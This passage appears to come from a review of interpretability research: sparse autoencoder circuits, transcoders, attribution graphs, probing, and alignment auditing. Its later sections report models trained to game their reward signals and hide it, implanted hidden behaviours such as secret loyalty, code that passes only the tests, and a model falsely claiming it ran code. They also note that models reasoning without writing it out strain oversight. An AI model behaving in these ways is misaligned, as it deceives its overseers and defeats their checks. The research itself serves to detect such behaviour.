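where *a* is the feature's activation on the original text and *a*′ is its activation on the other one. Two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient calculation give estimates for every feature at once. With *a*′ set to zero, this is Templeton and colleagues' method, apart from the sign.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from *a* to *a*′. If a later neuron is off at *a* but would switch on halfway to *a*′, the gradient at *a* misses its contribution. The estimates were accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where they were too low. The researchers improved them by measuring the gradient at ten points between the two values. They kept the features with large effects, then estimated the effects of the connections between those features in a similar way and kept the connections with large effects.

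The dictionaries failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept this error as an extra part of the model. Each error term can belong to a circuit and have a measured effect, but nobody can interpret it. Including the error terms keeps the model's behaviour intact and shows how much of a circuit the dictionary has failed to explain.

They measured faithfulness as

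(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(*M*) is the full model's average score, *m*(*C*) is the score with everything outside the circuit held at its average value, and *m*(∅) is the score with everything held there. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes, counting features and error terms, explained most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Removing just a few of the nodes in a feature circuit also destroyed the model's ability to do the task, which took hundreds of neurons in the other case.

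This comparison favors the features in two ways. First, one error term can carry information in hundreds of dimensions, far more than one neuron can. Performance fell severely when the researchers removed the error terms for the residual stream, and less when they removed those for the attention and MLP layers. Second, they used "neuron" for any single dimension of the activations they studied, including those of the residual stream, where single dimensions have no special meaning. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary MLP neurons would make equally large circuits.

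To see how the model works, the researchers read a smaller circuit for sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. This is a plausible account of how the model applies a grammatical rule, but the circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Larger circuits were much more faithful but would have taken more work to read.

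### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change how a classifier behaves. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every answer right by detecting gender and ignoring profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Their method, SHIFT, finds the features behind the classifier's answers. A person then judges which are irrelevant to the task and switches those off. The researchers inspected all 67 features in the circuit by hand and removed 55, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the classifier's lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

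| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no balanced data but performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on it. The researchers could not apply the same procedure to neurons because they found essentially none of them interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose neurons, the results were much worse than SHIFT's.

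This experiment is some of the best early evidence that feature circuits can be useful, because it measured a change in accuracy on people the classifier had not been trained to handle. It is still only one experiment on a small model. Although the method does not require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, the researchers had set up the gender problem themselves, and gender is easy to recognise. A subtler signal might be harder to spot among the features.

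Marks and colleagues also used an algorithm to choose which behaviours to study. They grouped pieces of text on which Pythia-70M seemed to be making similar predictions, then applied their method to find a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, where the model had to predict the next number in a sequence, the circuit combined features for counting upwards with features that detected a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A". This partly removed the need for a person to pick targets, but people still had to interpret the circuits, and the researchers described evaluating them as an open problem.

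### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of activations into the next. A feature before the layer may affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each of which can be on or off depending on the rest of the input, so a connection measured on one sentence may differ on another. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one text, without revealing whether English surnames would do the same.

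Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by training a sparse substitute for the MLP layer. Others had proposed such networks but had not explored them in detail. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the layer's input *x* and learns to predict the layer's output:

- *c* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)
- predicted output = *Dc* + *b*′

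Training minimises ‖MLP(*x*) − predicted output‖² + *λ*‖*c*‖₁. Each feature has an encoder direction *e*, a row of *E*, which determines when it activates. It also has a decoder direction *d*, a column of *D*, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer is

*c*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

The second factor is a weight that is the same for every input. If it is 0.6 and feature *i* is active at 5, feature *i* contributes 3 to feature *j*. If feature *i* is inactive, it contributes nothing. Researchers can therefore use the weights to list everything that could directly activate feature *j*, then use the activations to see what did so in a particular text. Contributions that pass through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend.

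Transcoders seemed to sacrifice little quality compared with sparse autoencoders. Across three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they balanced sparsity against prediction loss at least as well as the autoencoders did, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind comparison, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

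Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether circuits reveal anything that examples of activating text don't by trying to work out what features do without seeing those examples. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they traced contributions from earlier features and compared those features' encoder directions with the model's list of tokens. The contributing features responded to semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets, so the researchers guessed that the feature they were studying responds to semicolons between academic citations. Its strongest examples were such semicolons, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a stricter test than explaining a feature after seeing its examples, because the examples could have contradicted the guess.

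They also returned to the year-comparison task that Conmy and colleagues had used to test automated circuit discovery. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. In one important MLP layer, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to match them. The most important features responded to a range of years and promoted later ones. The transcoder never recovered the model's full performance, and adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because that feature promoted all years about equally.

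### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic applied this approach to a much larger model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An ordinary transcoder may need several near-identical features to carry "Copenhagen" through successive layers, but a cross-layer transcoder can use one. This shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

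Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder often changes the model's output. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the original and replacement models had the same most likely next token about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference and fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, by construction.

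An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. Even short prompts can produce millions of connections. An algorithm removes the least important parts of the graph, typically cutting the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, though the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

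*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) begins with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have identified the state first and then its capital. The attribution graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

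The researchers tested this in the real model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.
- Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

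The last test is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model gives California's capital. The graph also shows how one step leads to the next, which Templeton and colleagues' list of features for the Kobe Bryant question does not.

The method sometimes produced results the researchers had not expected. When Claude wrote a rhyming poem with a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began, and changing them changed that line's last word. The researchers had assumed that Claude improvises until the end of each line, but they found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

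### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there the explanation covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

The most serious gap is attention. The graphs show what information a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attends where it does. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the induction head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues had explained this in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

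Error terms can also hide the important steps. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly everything on the scrambled tokens was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs leave out inactive features too, even though a model may answer a question because something has suppressed a feature that would have made it decline.

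The dictionaries' known faults carry over into the circuits. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features for saying "during" cover different contexts, so researchers have to group them by hand, and a mechanism found on one prompt may be hard to recognise on another.

Finally, the transcoder might reach the right output in a different way from the model. The graphs predicted the effects of changing features fairly well over a few layers, but much less well over many. The researchers also usually changed groups of features at once and picked the range of layers where the effect was strongest. Their experiments therefore support the broad steps of a mechanism better than its details.

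A later paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extended the graphs to attention. It split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. With this method, the researchers confirmed some explanations they could not test before and found some unexpected mechanisms.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software that let others make attribution graphs of popular open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions of the method.

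### Reading a feature's role from the weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but researchers also want to know what a feature does in general. Transcoders make this possible in principle, because the connections between their features are fixed weights. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. The weights were easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features used for adding two-digit numbers.

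Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied a similar approach to ordinary autoencoder features. They compared each feature's encoder direction with the model's input tokens to see what might activate it, and its decoder direction with the output tokens to see what it promotes. They called a feature semantic if the top-ranked tokens had similar spellings and meanings and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few of them.

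About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic by the output test. These percentages depend on thresholds the researchers chose partly by inspection, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly matched input tokens and late ones mostly matched output tokens. To check that the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features and compared each with a non-semantic feature active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of its leading token.

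The other features may still be meaningful. A feature for errors in code need not promote any particular group of words. Some features may instead influence where the next layer's heads attend, which Liu and Deng found was most common in the middle layers. In preliminary work published by Anthropic in May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. These connections could help explain why labels based on the text that activates a feature are often a poor guide to steering.

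### Do circuits need dictionaries?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be small even when built from a model's own neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had worked on the original curve detectors, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. Ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

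If this holds for language models, researchers could do without dictionaries and avoid their split features and errors. Cammarata believes it does, but only as a working hypothesis, and the figure of 99–100% comes from an image model. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons, even when the team ignored the neurons' weak activations, but they still thought graphs made from neurons could be useful. The need for a dictionary is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2023, when polysemantic neurons were the main reason for building one.

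### What each explanation costs

The head-level circuit for indirect object identification is a useful comparison, because it shows what features add and what they leave out.

| Explanation | What it covers | What people had to interpret | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circuit for indirect objects | One task, in 15 sentence templates | 26 heads | MLP layers |
| Feature circuit for verb agreement | One sentence structure | 86 features and error terms | Error terms |
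| Attribution graph | One prompt | Often hundreds of features | Attention patterns and error terms |

Features let researchers trace a computation through the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left intact but did not explain. They can also reveal an intermediate concept, such as Texas, where a head-level circuit would show only that information had moved. But much of the explanation of indirect object identification concerns why certain heads attend to one name rather than the other. The 2025 attribution graphs took as given where heads attend, so they would have missed the central part of that circuit.

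A dictionary only has to be trained once, but for each new explanation someone still has to choose a prompt, read the features, group them and design experiments to check the result. Labels are also easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from examples of text, even for two-digit addition, where they could check each feature against every possible sum. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

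Language models are beginning to take over some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups the parts of a graph by what influences them and what they influence, then has a language model describe each group. It tests this on the Dallas question and similar ones, which people had already analysed by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for the labelling. If such methods prove reliable on unfamiliar behaviours, researchers could explain far more prompts than they can by hand, although a fluent description could still be wrong about the mechanism.

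Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's own team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding its cause.

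## Testing the catalogues on practical tasks

Researchers train a dictionary without specifying a task, but its features should still help with particular tasks if they are close to the concepts the model uses. Marks and colleagues had shown this for one case, removing gender from a profession classifier, but few other studies compared features with simple alternatives. In early 2025, two groups made that comparison for a common task, classifying texts by the activations they produce in a language model.

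### Linear probes and feature probes

The standard tool for this job is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. For an activation *x*, its score is

*w* · *x* + *b*

Researchers collect texts with and without some property, run the model on them, and adjust the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* until texts with the property score higher. Probes take little compute to train and need no dictionary, but they need labelled examples.

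A feature probe works the same way, except that its inputs are the activations of a few dictionary features. Researchers usually choose the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups of texts.

Apart from constants, an activation is the sum of its features' contributions and the reconstruction error *e*. The linear probe's weighted sum is therefore

*w* · *x* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*w* · *f*ᵢ) + *w* · *e*

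where *c*ᵢ is a feature's activation and *f*ᵢ its direction. A feature probe has to do without most of the terms in this sum and without the error. That is a handicap if the property depends on many features, or on something the dictionary misses. Researchers hoped it would be an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use anything in the activations, including accidental differences between the two groups of texts, such as punctuation. A few meaningful features might capture only the property itself.

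Both groups measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user asked for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

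The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a request contained. The unfamiliar data came from other collections and used disguises and harmless versions absent from training. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

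The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, a feature probe classified familiar prompts almost perfectly, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to do better.

The researchers wondered whether the fault lay with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had not been trained on the chat model's own replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The reconstructions were also missing some of the relevant information. Linear probes trained on reconstructed activations instead of the originals performed 0.002 worse on familiar test data and 0.048 worse on unfamiliar data. The further training reduced the loss on unfamiliar data only to 0.039.

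The features did help the researchers check their data. One of the best features for separating the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on them, so the result somewhat understates what the features contributed.

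### Another 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit features poorly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran their main tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Their feature probes used 16 or 128 features, drawn from public dictionaries of up to a million features.

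With so many dictionaries available, one of them will beat a linear probe on almost any dataset by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated someone who chooses the method that does best on a validation set, then tests it on separate data. They compared the outcome with and without feature probes among the options. The other options included linear probes and small neural networks.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because a method sometimes does best on the validation set by chance. The researchers had not expected much improvement in such easy conditions, so they also tried harder ones.

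| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | The property present in 5% to 95% of examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated texts | Often worse than a linear probe |

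A single feature used to detect the phrase "living room" failed on unfamiliar data because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had responded in every language that Templeton and colleagues reported, so one feature that works across languages is weak evidence that the rest of a catalogue will too.

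Some results favoured features at first. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for features on a single dataset when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their feature probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. When they gave the feature probes the whole text, on 60 of the datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the alternatives still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the alternatives could use the whole text too. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for features disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

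Sparse dictionary features also exposed faults in two datasets, but so did linear probes. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and often conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of sentences. The feature was frequently correct, as a panel of three language models classified about 25% of the labels as wrong. In the other dataset, a punctuation feature revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human-written texts in a space. To find this difference with a probe, the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it scored highest.

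The grammar feature kept one advantage over the linear probe: it agreed with the panel considerably more often on the mislabelled sentences, probably because it had not been fitted to the faulty labels. This result comes from only one feature and one dataset.

These experiments are a fair test of whether features make good detectors, and they show that features rarely do. They are a less direct test of whether the dictionaries are correct because, as Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out, even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage in probing.

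### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, in which case a few features could not capture it even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may lack some of the features that matter, which is plausible given that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data. Or the dictionary may represent accidental differences just as well as the real one, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not favour the right ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

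The team found the result disheartening, but would not have changed direction because of it alone. They also considered the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the steering comparison in AxBench, and a disappointing attempt by others to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simple methods. The team therefore gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suspected that the whole field had over-invested in them.

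They still kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several and thought them promising for investigating mysterious behaviour, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. Their next projects included comparing models before and after extra training, and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

This was a sensible decision about where to spend effort. Smith and colleagues were careful not to claim more, since a technique can fail at a task that doesn't suit it.

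### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. In detection and steering, someone names a concept at the start, such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge, and the method has to detect it or use it to steer the model, which many simple methods can do.

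Their main example is a method for finding out what makes people click on headlines:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature.
4. Label headlines directly for each description, and test whether it really predicts clicks.

The answers can be familiar ideas, such as surprise. They are unknown only in that the researcher could not have said beforehand which idea would matter. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model or sorting the texts by topic, and that people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

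An unreliable feature does less damage here because of the last step. If a feature for surprise misses a third of surprising headlines, perhaps because more specific features have absorbed those cases, a detector built on it will miss them too. But the feature can still suggest surprise as a hypothesis, and the final test uses labels rather than the feature.

Movva and others have also used this approach on chatbot training data that records which of two replies people prefer. They found that people often preferred toxic replies and often passed over replies emphasising environmental sustainability. A developer could easily train on such data without suspecting either pattern.

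The distinction explains most of the evidence, but not all of it. The faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found in their datasets were discoveries, and linear probes also led to them, though the probes needed labels and so depended on a question someone had already asked. Most of the positive examples also concern patterns in collections of text. The main exception is Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used transcoders to study a model. Discovering a dangerous behavior in a model is harder than discovering what people click on, because the model may not show the behavior while it is being observed.

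### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested this harder kind of discovery with an auditing game. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to hide that it was doing so. Four research teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

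People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it many times, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent suspected from the interpretability tools' output that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model.

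A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and training data searches were both key to winning. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) names the sparse autoencoder among the tools that helped in earlier auditing games.

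Features helped here by suggesting something to check, which is how Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using them. But the game is a single case with an artificial objective, and Anthropic had used it while developing the agents.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues turned the game into a much larger test. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The copies differed in how they were given the behaviour and how they were trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each copy 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

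The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tools did not use the model's internals. One used a second language model to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, and reached 53.2%. This can reveal things that a model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant.

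Features did help in a few cases, which the averages don't show. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. It did better still with three other tools, succeeding 14 or 15 times.

In another case, the agent failed to use a clue from the dictionary. The model tended to cheat on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

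A third model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read activations helped. Most of them, including the sparse autoencoder, used the model's activations on 50 general prompts, which may not have activated the relevant features. An auditor who looks at active features still needs a text that activates the relevant ones.

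These results might improve with a more capable agent, since much of the problem was the agent's poor use of its tools. Another company, Goodfire, had released the dictionary for the standard version of Llama, so it could easily lack features for habits that a model acquired later. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so the test could overstate how well all the tools work.

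### Which evidence bears on unforeseen problems

The probing studies and the auditing game can both be right because they involve different tasks. Training a linear probe requires examples of a property, so someone must already have thought of that property. A probe for harmful intent can recognise unfamiliar disguises, but it won't reveal that a model favours Anthropic's researchers. The probes' better performance therefore weakens the hope that a catalogue would also provide ready-made detectors, but not the enumeration argument, which was about problems that nobody had foreseen. An auditor who becomes suspicious because of a feature would probably do best to collect examples and train a probe.

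The auditing experiments bear directly on unforeseen problems, but they give limited support to Elhage and colleagues' original hope of being able to say that a model never deceives anyone. That claim depends on having missed nothing, whereas an auditor can win an auditing game with one helpful feature. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the agent failed to identify it in nearly two thirds of its attempts, and adding a sparse autoencoder hardly changed this. So an auditor who searches a dictionary and finds nothing wrong has learned little about whether the model is safe.

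### What laboratories use in 2026

Google DeepMind continued to supply dictionaries to others after lowering the priority of its own research, and released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Goodfire, which made the dictionary in AuditBench, has published work that supports an alternative to dictionaries. In November 2026, its researchers Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. The paper accompanies Cammarata's essay, which argues for studying a network's neurons directly.

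Anthropic reports its use of sparse autoencoders in its system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. In February 2026, it listed sparse autoencoder features among the methods it had tried while assessing Claude Opus 4.6, along with attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, according to an outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*. The features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour, much as Templeton and colleagues had done in 2024.

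By September, Anthropic was using a different tool for this work. The section on the model's internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders and does not mention sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders from two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

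In one example from the system card, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote new code for the computer opponent in a game and claimed that one version of the code had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. Descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reported that agents with this tool did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

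However, Karvonen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that none of these tools helped explain ordinary behaviour. They used AI agents to find thousands of unexpected behaviours, such as a coding mistake that seemed to result from misleading parameter names. The agents edited the prompts, for instance by renaming the parameters, and measured whether the behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the result of each edit, and it did no better with a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle than by reading the conversation alone.

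The tools usually produced descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never of a causal link between them. Both were usually visible in the conversation anyway. The behaviours in this test were simpler than most in system cards, and the tools may be more useful where a model conceals something. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by experiment. They also noted that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone.

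Anthropic has a growing reason to want such tools to work. When Lindsey explained his team's new priorities in December 2026, he wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models put less of their reasoning into words, developers will depend more on reading activations to notice misbehaviour.
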